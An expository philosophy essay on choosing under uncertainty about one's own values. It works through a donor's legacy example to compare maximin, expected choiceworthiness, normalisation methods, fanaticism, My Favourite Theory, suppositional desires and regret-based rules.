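# Choosing under uncertain goals: reasonable judgement and deductive decision rules

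## What is it to choose without being sure what one ultimately values?

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. An agent, usually an individual person, must choose one of several options. The outcome depends on her choice and often also on conditions outside her control, which decision theorists call states of the world. Normative decision theorists ask what a rational agent would choose. They have a detailed and widely accepted answer for an agent who does not know which state she is in. They can offer much less to an agent who knows the outcomes well enough but is unsure how much each one matters, because she is unsure what she ultimately values.

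The standard answer is easiest to see in a small case. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, considers whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and she puts the chance that it is at 50%. A year aboard without storm damage gets the number 200, a year aboard with damage gets 20, and life at home gets 100 whatever the condition of the boat. These numbers are utilities: they measure how desirable each outcome is for the agent. To find an option's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that would bring it about, and adds up the results:

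EU(option) = p(state 1) × u(outcome 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome 2) + …

The boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and home has 100, so on expected utility theory she should take the boat. The probabilities in such a sum are usually the agent's credences, her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Some philosophers prefer the probabilities that her evidence supports, which can differ from her credences if she has misjudged it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*).

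The utilities can be measured, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how with three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales work equally well because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. The zero point and the unit are conventions, which is harmless as long as there is a single scale.

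### Why the standard theory takes utilities as given

The lottery procedure starts from preferences the agent already has, and she does not ask at any step whether they are the right ones. This omission is partly deliberate. As Thoma explains, theorists often read expected utility theory as an account of instrumental rationality, of taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. On that reading, the theory is minimal and does not address which desires are appropriate.

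Many decision theorists regard utility as just a convenient summary of preferences. They prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for instance, that she can rank any two options and that her rankings never run in a circle), then some utility function represents them. On this view, an agent who wonders what utility she *should* attach to an outcome seems confused, because the numbers follow from the preferences she already has.

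Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, think that this picture has led decision theorists to overlook a real problem. They point to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best-known version of expected utility theory. Savage represented a decision as a table of options, states and consequences. Such a table does not imply that the agent knows what each consequence is worth. That is an extra assumption, and a natural one in Savage's own illustration, where a cook has no doubts about the value of omelettes and wonders only whether the sixth egg is rotten.

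Some decades earlier, in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, the organisation theorist James March (1978) had made the general point that rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. By then, twenty years of behavioural research had changed how theorists handled the first guess and had led to the study of bounded rationality (roughly, choice by agents with limited information and limited ability to calculate). Work on the second guess had only recently begun.

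March's wording, though, leaves open whether the task is to guess one's future preferences or to work out what matters. These are different tasks, because a person might guess correctly what she will prefer in ten years and still not know whether she ought to prefer it. It helps to separate them before asking how anyone should choose.

### Facts, tastes, values and imprecision

In an example from Bradley and Drechsler, the prize in a lottery is the latest Porsche. An entrant may be unsure what the prize is worth to him because he does not know how fast, safe or comfortable the car is. This is uncertainty about facts, and a fuller description of the car removes it. But even if he had complete specifications for the Porsche and a rival Ferrari, and could compare them on every dimension, he might still not know whether speed matters more than safety. More facts about the cars would not resolve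 this uncertainty, because it is about values.

Bradley and Drechsler find it plausible that a car buyer who is unsure what he values is missing a fact about himself. He has tastes he does not fully know, and a few test drives would reveal them. They find a similar account plausible for policies whose effects depend on what other people turn out to want, but they doubt that it covers every case. Someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing cannot settle the matter by consulting her future tastes, because the choice will shape them. Each activity would teach her to appreciate different skills. And someone torn between helping a friend and pursuing her own interests is usually trying to work out what she should prefer, not to predict what she does prefer.

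Having imprecise values is different from being uncertain about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory raises the question of whether an agent should be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. A thoughtful person may fail to rank these, yet neither consider them equally good nor suppose that there is an exchange rate she has yet to discover. Her values may not be that exact. Someone who is uncertain about values, in the strict sense, thinks that one answer is right, or at least better supported than its rivals, but does not know which. In practice the two conditions can be hard to tell apart, even for the person concerned. Bradley and Drechsler's definition of value uncertainty covers both values that are unknown and values that do not exist yet and that the agent has to construct.

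A value hypothesis is a possible account of what ultimately matters to the agent, and it assigns a score to every option. An agent has uncertain goals when she takes more than one value hypothesis seriously and does not know which is right. The goals need not be moral. The car buyer has uncertain goals, and so does someone who cannot decide between a life of achievement and a life of ease.

### Can one turn doubts about values into doubts about the world?

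It would be convenient if an agent could treat uncertainty about what she ultimately values like uncertainty about facts. She could then assign a probability to "nature matters more than human welfare", just as she would to "it will rain tomorrow", and apply standard decision theory.

Bradley and Drechsler argue that the conversion is possible but often makes the agent's factual uncertainty more severe. Their argument depends on a scale of severity. An agent is certain when the value of a judgement is given or known. Her uncertainty is mild when she has enough information for a precise judgement, such as a definite probability, and severe when her information supports only a partial or imprecise one. In the extreme case, ignorance, she has no relevant information. If she takes value judgements to express beliefs about objective normative facts, her uncertainty about values becomes a kind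 of factual uncertainty. But she then needs probabilities for evaluative propositions as well as for the weather and the egg. Evaluative propositions are much harder to settle, so she will often be unable to justify any precise figure. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of the carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that evaluative propositions are harder to settle, and Bradley and Drechsler assert this more than they derive it. The claim has clear exceptions. Hardly anyone doubts that pointless suffering is bad, while nobody can assign a precise probability to the answers to plenty of ordinary empirical questions, such as the price of copper in twenty years. The claim still seems right as a generalisation about the hard cases. A person who is torn between two accounts of what matters has usually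 heard the main considerations already, and no forthcoming measurement would decide between them.

The alternative is to treat uncertainty about values as a distinct kind of uncertainty that appears directly in the agent's utilities. When it is mild, the formal theory needs no revision. Someone unsure which of two goods is better may prefer a mix of both to only one of them, and her utilities for the bundles will reflect this. When it is severe, Bradley and Drechsler recommend that she work with a set of utility functions. Each function represents one way her doubts might be resolved, and she discards any that experience or deliberation shows to be untenable. The set represents her uncertainty faithfully, but she still needs a rule for choosing with it. Bradley and Drechsler mention using the average utility, the minimum utility, or a weighted average of the highest and the lowest, but do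 not decide between them.

### A legacy to give

For example, a woman has a legacy to give away and is considering three uses for it: a clinic, a forest reserve, and a mixed programme that does some of the work of each. She knows what each gift would achieve, so her only uncertainty is whether human welfare or intact nature is what ultimately matters. She has a credence of 0.6 in the first value hypothesis and 0.4 in the second, and the options score as follows.

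| Option | Human welfare (credence 0.6) | Intact nature (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 2 |
| Mixed programme | 5 | 5 |
| Forest | 0 | 12 |

The table gives her exact credences in the two hypotheses, which makes her uncertainty mild by Bradley and Drechsler's standard. A real donor might be able to say only that welfare is more likely than not. The table also makes the large assumption that both hypotheses share a common scale, so that a point in one column counts for as much as a point in the other. The lottery procedure fixes no common unit even for two people with identical rankings, since one may love Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option. Philosophers disagree about whether comparisons between rival moral theories make sense at all. For now, we assume that the two scales are comparable.

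The least controversial test she could apply is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value hypothesis and better on at least one. For example, she could dismiss a badly run clinic that scored 8 for welfare and 1 for nature, because the good clinic scores 10 and 2. Dominance needs no credences and no common scale, because it only compares scores under the same value hypothesis. But it eliminates none of her actual options. The clinic scores 10 for welfare and 2 for nature, the mixed programme 5 and 5, and the forest 0 and 12, so any option that beats another on welfare loses to it on nature.

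Maximin goes further and selects the option whose worst score is highest. The clinic's worst score is 2, the mixed programme's is 5 and the forest's is 0, so maximin selects the mixed programme. If the woman's set of utility functions contains only her two hypotheses, this is the same as ranking the options by their minimum utility, one of the measures that Bradley and Drechsler leave open.

Maximin makes no use of her credences, so she would get the same answer if she were 95% confident in welfare. That verdict also depends heavily on the common scale. Multiplying every score in the nature column by three doesn't change how the nature hypothesis ranks the options or the relative gaps between them. But the clinic then scores 10 and 6, the mixed programme 5 and 15, and the forest 0 and 36. The worst scores are 6, 5 and 0, so maximin now picks the clinic.

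The mixed programme is best on neither hypothesis, so in choosing it the woman can be certain that some other gift would have been better. This may also seem odd, but it doesn't rule the programme out, as a case of Frank Jackson's shows. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will partly relieve it, or with B or C, one of which will cure it completely while the other will kill the patient. She cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral uncertainty assigns 90 to partial relief, 100 to a cure and −100 to death, so A has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others 0. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. The parallel is imperfect, since A is nearly as good as the cure, while the mixed programme is well behind the best option on either hypothesis. Decision theorists call such a shortfall regret, and whether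 it should guide the choice is a separate question from how bad the worst score is.

### Deductive criteria and reasonable choices

Dominance, maximin and expected utility maximisation are all deductive criteria, which are rules whose results follow by logic or arithmetic from stated inputs. For example, anyone who accepts the table and maximin must accept the mixed programme. If someone applies maximin to the table and gets the forest, she has made a mistake that others can point out.

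The inputs may be open to dispute, and a derivation can't show that they are correct. March begins *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1988 reprint) with a student who asked him whether the methods of decision theory might make people's decisions worse. March replied that the case for the methods rested mainly on clients' willingness to pay for them and on theorems proving that certain procedures were superior in certain situations, provided that people specified the situation and applied the procedure correctly. For someone with uncertain goals, specifying the situation correctly is most of the difficulty. In the legacy case, the woman has to pick a rule and get right the list of hypotheses (perhaps it should include that she owes something to the wishes of whoever left her the money), the scores, the common scale, and the credences if her rule uses them.

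A reasonable choice, by contrast, is supported by arguments that do not entail it, and an informed critic cannot show it to be mistaken. Several options may qualify at once. The woman might fund the clinic because she is more confident in welfare than in nature and the clinic does so well on welfare. Her brother, with the same table and the same credences, might fund the mixed programme because he is unwilling to leave either value with almost nothing. Neither argument is a proof, and both may survive criticism. A choice of the badly run clinic would not, because the better one was available. Accounts of reasonableness differ on how much support an argument must give and on what counts as showing a choice to be mistaken.

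Authors use "rational" and "reasonable" differently. For many decision theorists, a rational agent is one whose preferences fit together, however strange they may be. Thoma notes that others think some ends are irrational in themselves, so they consider expected utility theory at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, "reasonable" describes beliefs that suit the situation, a requirement that the minimal account of rationality leaves out. March thought his reply to the student was correct but allowed that it might not have been reasonable.

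On the definitions given here, a choice can be both deductively derived and reasonable. If the woman follows maximin, she can derive the mixed programme from her table. If asked why she chose maximin over a rule that uses her credences, she cannot answer from the table and has to give reasons that support maximin without entailing it.

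## Can uncertainty about values be averaged like uncertainty about facts?

The obvious rival to maximin is a rule that uses the woman's credences, and the best-known one simply carries expected utility theory over from facts to values. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this rule under the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By an option's choiceworthiness they mean the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral theory. They write about moral theories, but the rule works in the same way for any value hypotheses that score the options:

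EC(option) = credence in hypothesis 1 × score on hypothesis 1 + credence in hypothesis 2 × score on hypothesis 2 + …

For the legacy, the sums are:

- Clinic: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- Mixed programme: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0
- Forest: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.8

So the woman should fund the clinic. If she came to think nature more likely than welfare, the forest would overtake it. The mixed programme can't win at any credence, because it always averages 5 and the better of the other two never averages less than 6. (Ranking the options by expected avoidable harm, smallest first, gives the same order.)

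### The argument from factual uncertainty

The main argument for averaging is that there seems to be no good reason to treat uncertainty about values differently from other uncertainty. We can sort the propositions we are unsure about in many ways, such as by whether they are necessary or contingent, or whether they concern biology, but nobody uses a separate decision theory for each class. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to make an exception only for propositions about value.

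Whether a moral theory is true, unlike whether it will rain, is not a matter of chance, because the theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The same holds for mathematical claims, yet expected utility theory still gives sensible advice about them. For example, someone who has not worked out the 1000th digit of π should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

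They also describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, it might be worth a lot to her to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

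I find little to dispute in this example, but it differs from the legacy. Sophie has a single view of how bad it is to eat a person, and she doubts only whether chickens fall under it, so the stakes are the same size whichever kind of doubt she has. The donor, by contrast, has two accounts of what matters, each with its own scores. MacAskill and colleagues accordingly limit their case for averaging to situations where each theory determines how large one gap between options is relative to another (an interval scale) and where the sizes of gaps can be compared across theories.

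The argument also depends on which theory of factual uncertainty is right. Some philosophers think that a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this, and would accept it for values if it is right for facts. They say the same about imprecise credences. This partly answers Bradley and Drechsler's worry that precise probabilities for evaluative propositions are hard to justify, since the same difficulty arises for facts, and any rule that handles it there can be used for values too. In the legacy case, the donor does not need a precise credence if welfare is more likely than not, because every credence above one half favours the clinic.

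A second argument uses cases with lopsided stakes. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She can cure the man, cure both chimpanzees, or split the drug, which would leave the man at 99% health and each chimpanzee at 50%. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare. On the first view, splitting the drug scores 99 and giving it all to the man scores 100. On the second view, splitting it scores 199 and giving it all to the chimpanzees scores 200. Splitting the drug scores one point less than the best option on each view, but it avoids the very large loss that each alternative risks, so it has by far the highest average. It also seems clearly right, although Susan is certain that it is not the best option.

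This is Jackson's skin complaint case, with moral doubt in place of medical doubt. It is evidence against any rule that always picks an option that is best on some hypothesis. It is weaker evidence for averaging in particular, because maximin would also split the drug.

### What the axioms establish

Analogies and cases do not show why the donor should take a weighted sum rather than combine the scores in some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that helps answer this question. It concerns how to combine the welfare of different people, but we can replace the people with value hypotheses. The theorem then needs three premises.

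1. Each hypothesis ranks all the options, and all lotteries over them, in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are the standard conditions behind expected utility. Besides a complete ranking without circles, they require that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse their order.
2. The donor's overall ranking, which takes her uncertainty into account, satisfies the same axioms.
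3. If two options are equally good on every hypothesis, they are equally good overall, and if one dominates the other, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition.

From the third premise, the overall value of an option can depend only on its scores for welfare and nature. Now take a coin toss between two options. By the first premise, its welfare score is halfway between theirs, and so is its nature score. By the second, its overall value is also halfway between theirs. The same is true at any other odds. The only way to assign overall values that behave like this for every lottery is to use a weighted sum of the two scores (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice):

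Overall value = a × welfare score + b × nature score

The dominance half of the Pareto condition makes both weights positive.

These premises imply that the mixed programme can't be the best option, whatever the weights are. A coin toss between the clinic and the forest scores 5 on welfare and 7 on nature, while the mixed programme scores 5 on each, so the toss is better by the Pareto condition. But a lottery can't be better than every one of its prizes, so the clinic or the forest must also be better than the mixed programme. The brother who preferred the mixed programme therefore has to reject a premise, and he could give either of two reasons, neither of which seems absurd to me. He could say that a coin toss which leaves nature with either 2 or 12 is not as good for nature as a certain 7. Or he could say that he objects to leaving one of the two values with almost nothing, whichever way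 the coin lands, and that his overall ranking need not treat lotteries as the axioms require.

The theorem also does not determine what the weights *a* and *b* represent. They could be the donor's credences, 0.6 and 0.4. But suppose another donor has a credence of 0.9 in welfare and 0.1 in nature, and thinks that one point in the nature column is worth six in the welfare column. Her weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which are also in the ratio of three to two, so the two donors would rank every option and every lottery identically. We cannot tell from their rankings how confident each donor is in each hypothesis or how much each thinks is at stake. We can recover the credences from the weights only after fixing the size of a point on each hypothesis, and the theorem does not do that.

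In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) argues for maximising expected value when an agent is unsure which axiology (theory of what is good) is correct. He holds that this view needs both an argument and an account of what makes a gain on one axiology larger than a gain on another. His argument, like the version above, includes a Pareto condition and conformity with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He adds what he calls prospect-explications and discusses constructivism about the comparisons. Constructivists hold, roughly, that we arrive at these comparisons by working out how to choose when we are unsure, rather than finding them in the theories themselves. If so, the donor can't look up the exchange rate between welfare and nature and then calculate, because settling the rate is part of deciding what to do.

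### Finding a common scale

The rate can change which option wins. If we multiply every nature score by ten, the averages become 14 for the clinic, 23 for the mixed programme and 48 for the forest, so the forest wins. A much smaller change is enough for the forest to overtake the clinic, since this happens as soon as a nature point is worth more than one and a half welfare points. Adding the same number to every nature score doesn't change the order. Adding 100, for example, would raise each average by 40.

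Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two reasons for doubting that there is a correct rate for converting between theories' values. The Reference Problem is that different theories may measure different things. Human welfare and intact nature may lack a common unit, just as weight and temperature do. The Scale Problem arises even if the theories measure the same thing. Someone might be certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure how much more. Each version of that view fixes its numbers only up to a choice of unit and zero point, so it doesn't determine how they compare with another version's numbers.

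In some cases the comparison nevertheless looks easy. Both of Susan's theories give the same value to curing the man, which provides a common unit. Building on this kind of idea, Tarsney (2017) proposes in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that we should compare and combine moral theories based on their content, including the deeper claims that explain their value assignments, and not only on the pattern of their scores. The donor could use this method if her nature hypothesis also gave some weight to human health. If it gives none, she has no shared item to start from.

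MacAskill and colleagues also try to estimate a rate from intuitions, using Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. On the ordinary view, it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that much money, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. So not giving, if Singer is right, is at least ten times as bad a mistake as giving is if he is wrong. Anyone with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's conclusion should therefore give. The intuition is less firm when the chance of rescue is one in a hundred, and someone whose credence is below 1% may perhaps keep the money. They acknowledge that this is rough, and it gives no clear answer for credences between 1% and 10%, but it shows that a comparison can be informative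 without being exact.

Another approach is to impose a common scale. For example, the donor could score the worst available option on each hypothesis as 0 and the best as 1. The welfare scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the nature scores become 0, 0.3 and 1. The clinic then averages 0.60, the mixed programme 0.42 and the forest 0.40. Multiplying the original nature column by ten would not change these results, because the rescaling divides out the original unit.

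This method, called range normalisation, is sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose the donor could also fund a clinic that would harm its patients and score −10 for welfare and 2 for nature. The good clinic dominates it, but adding it doubles the range of the welfare scores, so the good clinic's normalised lead over the forest on welfare shrinks from 1 to 0.5. The forest now averages 0.70, while the good clinic still averages 0.60. It would be strange for the donor to switch to the forest because she had learned of a worse clinic.

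MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of the scores, which measures how far they spread around their average. The clinic again ranks first in the original case. But if the donor calculates the variance over the options available to her, the dreadful clinic has the same effect as before.

| Treatment of the scores | Clinic | Mixed programme | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
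| Nature multiplied by ten | 14 | 23 | 48 |
| Range set to 0–1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Range set to 0–1, dreadful clinic added | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Equal variance | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Equal variance, dreadful clinic added | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can produce circular rankings across different choice situations, and they defend this. It seems harder to accept that normalisation removes any difference in how much is at stake, including real differences. If the forest holds the last members of a thousand species, the donor might reasonably think that the choice matters more on the nature hypothesis than on the other. Neither equal ranges nor equal variances can reflect this. Normalisation is best seen as a fallback when no comparison of the stakes is available, which is how MacAskill and colleagues use the variance method.

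### Fanaticism

If the scales are comparable, averaging has the opposite problem. A hypothesis that the donor finds very unlikely can decide her choice if it assigns large enough scores. Suppose she has a credence of 0.01 in a third hypothesis on which the forest is 1,000 points better than the clinic. This adds 10 points in the forest's favour, which outweighs the clinic's lead of 2. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or swamping.

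*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot. The robot can enter an open room where it sees one collapsed person, or break down the door of a closed room where it estimates a 50% chance that four people are trapped. A utilitarian theory, with credence 0.99, assigns −1 to the closed room and −2 to the open room. A deontological theory with a very strong duty to save a person in plain danger has credence 0.01 and assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one. The robot therefore enters the open room because of a theory that it considers almost certainly false.

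Szabo and colleagues model the theories as voters and weight each theory's vote by its credence. Averaging then corresponds to what social choice theorists call weighted utilitarianism. They call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking by themselves, contrary to the ranking the original theories would give. A rule is Pascalian if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5. They prove that averaging is Pascalian. Maximin is also Pascalian, because it ignores credences and a single sufficiently pessimistic theory can determine its ranking.

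They propose two alternatives. The first is a trimmed mean, which sets aside the theories that give each option its lowest and highest scores, up to a share *k* of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With *k* at 0.1, the robot disregards the deontological theory and goes to the closed room. This rule is fanatical only for theories whose combined credence exceeds *k*. The second ranks options by their weighted median score, the score with no more than half of the credence on either side. It is not fanatical at all.

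The legacy case shows the drawbacks of these rules. With *k* at 0.1, trimming changes nothing because nature has a credence of 0.4, so the forest still wins if we multiply the nature scores by ten. With *k* at 0.4 or more, nature drops out completely. The median rule would ignore nature even if its stakes were a million times greater, because welfare has more than half of the credence. It also respects dominance only in part. A clinic that scored 10 and 1 would tie with the actual clinic, which scores 10 and 2, because both have a median of 10. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that less fanatical rules are less sensitive to stakes. They expect the best solution to be a compromise with a moderate amount of trimming, but they do not say how much.

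It also matters where the −10,000 comes from. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and they describe the deontological scores as a numerical stand-in for the force of an obligation. They deny that one can simply normalise the difference away, since some moral views do treat certain acts as enormously worse than others. That may be right, but someone chose the number, and if a strict duty had received −100 and −10 instead, the robot would have gone to the closed room. It makes sense to check whether the comparison between theories is sound before blaming the averaging rule for a fanatical verdict.

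### Following the most likely hypothesis

An agent could avoid both comparisons and fanaticism by acting on whichever hypothesis she finds most likely. This rule is called My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. Under this rule, the donor should fund the clinic, because welfare has a credence of 0.6. Multiplying the nature scores by ten would not change the choice.

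The simplest form of the rule has two defects that are easy to repair. First, if the favourite theory permits two options, the rule permits both, even when a less favoured theory forbids one of them. In such cases, Gustafsson and Torpman defer to the next most credible theory. Second, if two theories tie for first place, an agent might alternate between them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone evenly split on abortion who sabotages a clinic one day and punishes himself for it the next. Gustafsson and Torpman rule this out by requiring him to stay with the theory he has not violated most recently.

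How to count theories is a more serious problem. Suppose the donor learns that "human welfare" covers two views, one that values pleasure and one that values getting what one wants. Both give the clinic 10, the mixed programme 5 and the forest 0. She splits her credence equally between them, so she now has 0.3 in each and 0.4 in nature. If she acts on her favourite theory, which is now nature, she should fund the forest, yet she is just as confident as before that the clinic is the best option. Averaging avoids this problem because the clinic's average is still 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

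Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice in which their prescriptions differ. This removes the arbitrariness. If the donor is certain that the two welfare views will never differ in any choice she faces, their credences add up to 0.6 and she funds the clinic. But she can hardly be certain of that, since people often want things that bring them no pleasure. MacAskill and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a realistic agent will have a tiny credence even in her favourite theory. In their example, an agent has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the view that benefits to the worse off matter more, with 1% in each of 98 versions that differ in rare cases. Under the rule she must follow utilitarianism, even though all 98 versions agree about the choice in front of her.

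She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favourite Option. This rule handles the split correctly, and the donor funds the clinic. But it ignores stakes, so Susan would have to give the whole vial to either the man or the chimpanzees, because splitting it is certain not to be best. Gustafsson has also suggested grouping theories that are comparable with one another and averaging within the group that has the highest total credence. If the two welfare views are comparable with each other but not with the nature view, the donor again funds the clinic. The 98 versions still cause trouble if none of them are comparable.

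More recently, Gustafsson has rejected the rule he once defended. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. Suppose, for example, that the donor is about to read more on the subject and is equally likely to come to favour welfare or nature. She will then face a choice in which following the hypothesis she favours gains 1 point on that hypothesis and loses 5 on the other. If she plans to follow her favourite, each hypothesis has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 5, an average loss of 2. If she plans to do the opposite, each has an average gain of 2.

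This argument does not compare points across hypotheses, so a defender of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss it on that ground. According to Gustafsson, the problem extends to other rules that avoid such comparisons, including My Favourite Option and variance normalisation. Normalising would not help in the example just given, because when there are only two options, equalising the ranges or the variances always selects the option that is better under the more likely hypothesis.

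### Asking what one would want if a hypothesis were true

Makins thinks that the trouble with averaging comes from taking the scores from the theories. Expected utility theory uses the agent's own preferences, and he finds it odd that a rule modelled on it leaves them out. He would have the agent ask how much she desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, and average the answers:

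ED(option) = desire for it supposing hypothesis 1 × credence in hypothesis 1 + desire for it supposing hypothesis 2 × credence in hypothesis 2 + …

These suppositional desires reflect everything the agent cares about, including her own interests. According to Makins, this removes several difficulties. A theory need not supply any numbers. The commandment against false witness does not assign a score to telling a friend that he sings badly, but someone can still consider how much she would want to tell him if the commandment were binding. The desires belong to a single person, so they are already on one scale. And a theory with enormous stakes need not dominate the decision, because an agent may be only moderately moved by it even supposing it is true. Makins argues that such a muted response isn't instrumentally irrational, although it may be open to moral criticism.

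The proposal can also make sense of the brother's choice. Suppose he dislikes leaving either value with almost nothing, so his desire for the mixed programme is 8 supposing welfare is what matters and 9 supposing nature is, while his desires for the other two options match the original scores. The mixed programme then averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, well above the clinic's 6.8. But with suitable desires, any of the three gifts can have the highest average, and the rule provides no basis for criticising the desires themselves.

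It is also doubtful whether desires under different suppositions share a scale. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating things, so comparing desires under different suppositions is confused. Makins replies that we easily make such comparisons for beliefs, as when we ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. But probabilities run from 0 to 1, whereas desires have no fixed end points, so the comparison with belief seems weaker than he suggests. Makins has a stronger case with Bradley's own example of finding the beach desirable if it is sunny and not at all desirable if it rains.

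Some philosophers hold that anyone who judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it. Makins can accept a weak version of this view, in which other motives may outweigh the moral one. He concedes that swamping would return under a strong version, in which the moral motive always outweighs the others.

His account works best for someone who knows how much she cares about doing right and is unsure only about what is right. The donor is also trying to decide how much to care about nature, so she may have no settled answer to how strongly she would want the forest if intact nature were what ultimately mattered. She can still choose a number and calculate with it, but in choosing it she makes a decision about her values before the calculation begins.

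## Does minimising avoidable harm settle the choice?

Suppose the woman with the legacy funds the clinic, and intact nature is in fact what matters. Her gift scores 2 on the nature hypothesis, whereas the forest would have scored 12. The difference of 10 points is the avoidable harm, or regret, of her choice, however she feels afterwards. For an option *a* and a value hypothesis *v*,

R(a, v) = [max over b of v(b)] − v(a)

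Here v(a) is the score of option *a* on hypothesis *v*, and *b* runs through all the available options, including *a*. Regret is therefore never negative, and it is zero for the best option on each hypothesis. "Harm" here means any shortfall from the best available option, so it is much broader than the avoidable suffering that Karl Popper wanted public policy to reduce.

A donor who wants to keep avoidable harm small could minimise either her expected regret, using her credences as weights, or the largest regret she might incur. The two rules require different inputs and lead to different choices about the legacy.

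| Option | Regret if welfare matters | Regret if nature matters | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Mixed programme | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Forest | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 |

### Expected regret

Minimising expected regret always gives the same answer as maximising expected choiceworthiness. To see why, write p(v) for the donor's credence in hypothesis *v*, and Σ for adding up over the hypotheses. The expected regret of option *a* is then

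Σ p(v) × ([max over b of v(b)] − v(a)) = Σ p(v) × [max over b of v(b)] − Σ p(v) × v(a)

The last sum is the option's expected choiceworthiness. The sum before it is what the donor would achieve on average if she could always find out which hypothesis was right before choosing. For the legacy, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8, and subtracting the three options' expected choiceworthiness of 6.8, 5.0 and 4.8 gives expected regrets of 4.0, 5.8 and 6.0. Since we subtract from the same number for every option, the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness always has the lowest expected regret.

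*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes this equivalence as well known. Because of it, a donor who thinks about harm to avoid instead of value to gain still faces the difficulties of averaging. She needs credences and a common scale, and fanaticism is still a problem.

### The largest regret

Minimax regret, which Savage and the economist Jürg Niehans proposed independently, needs no credences. The donor finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option with the smallest one. With all three gifts available, the largest regrets are 10 for the clinic, 7 for the mixed programme and 10 for the forest, so she should choose the mixed programme, which is the gift her brother preferred.

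Now suppose the forest is not for sale. The best available score on the nature hypothesis drops to 5, so the clinic falls short by only 3, while the mixed programme still falls 5 short on welfare. The donor should therefore fund the clinic. If the forest comes back on the market, she should switch to the mixed programme, although she doesn't buy the forest in either case.

If the clinic drops out instead, the forest wins, because its largest regret is 5 and the mixed programme's is 7. So the mixed programme loses to each of the other gifts when only two are on offer, but wins when all three are. With two hypotheses and two options, neither of which dominates the other, minimax regret is equivalent to weighting the hypotheses equally and choosing the option with the higher total score. The clinic and the forest each total 12, and the mixed programme totals 10. This equivalence can fail when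 there is a third option, as it does here.

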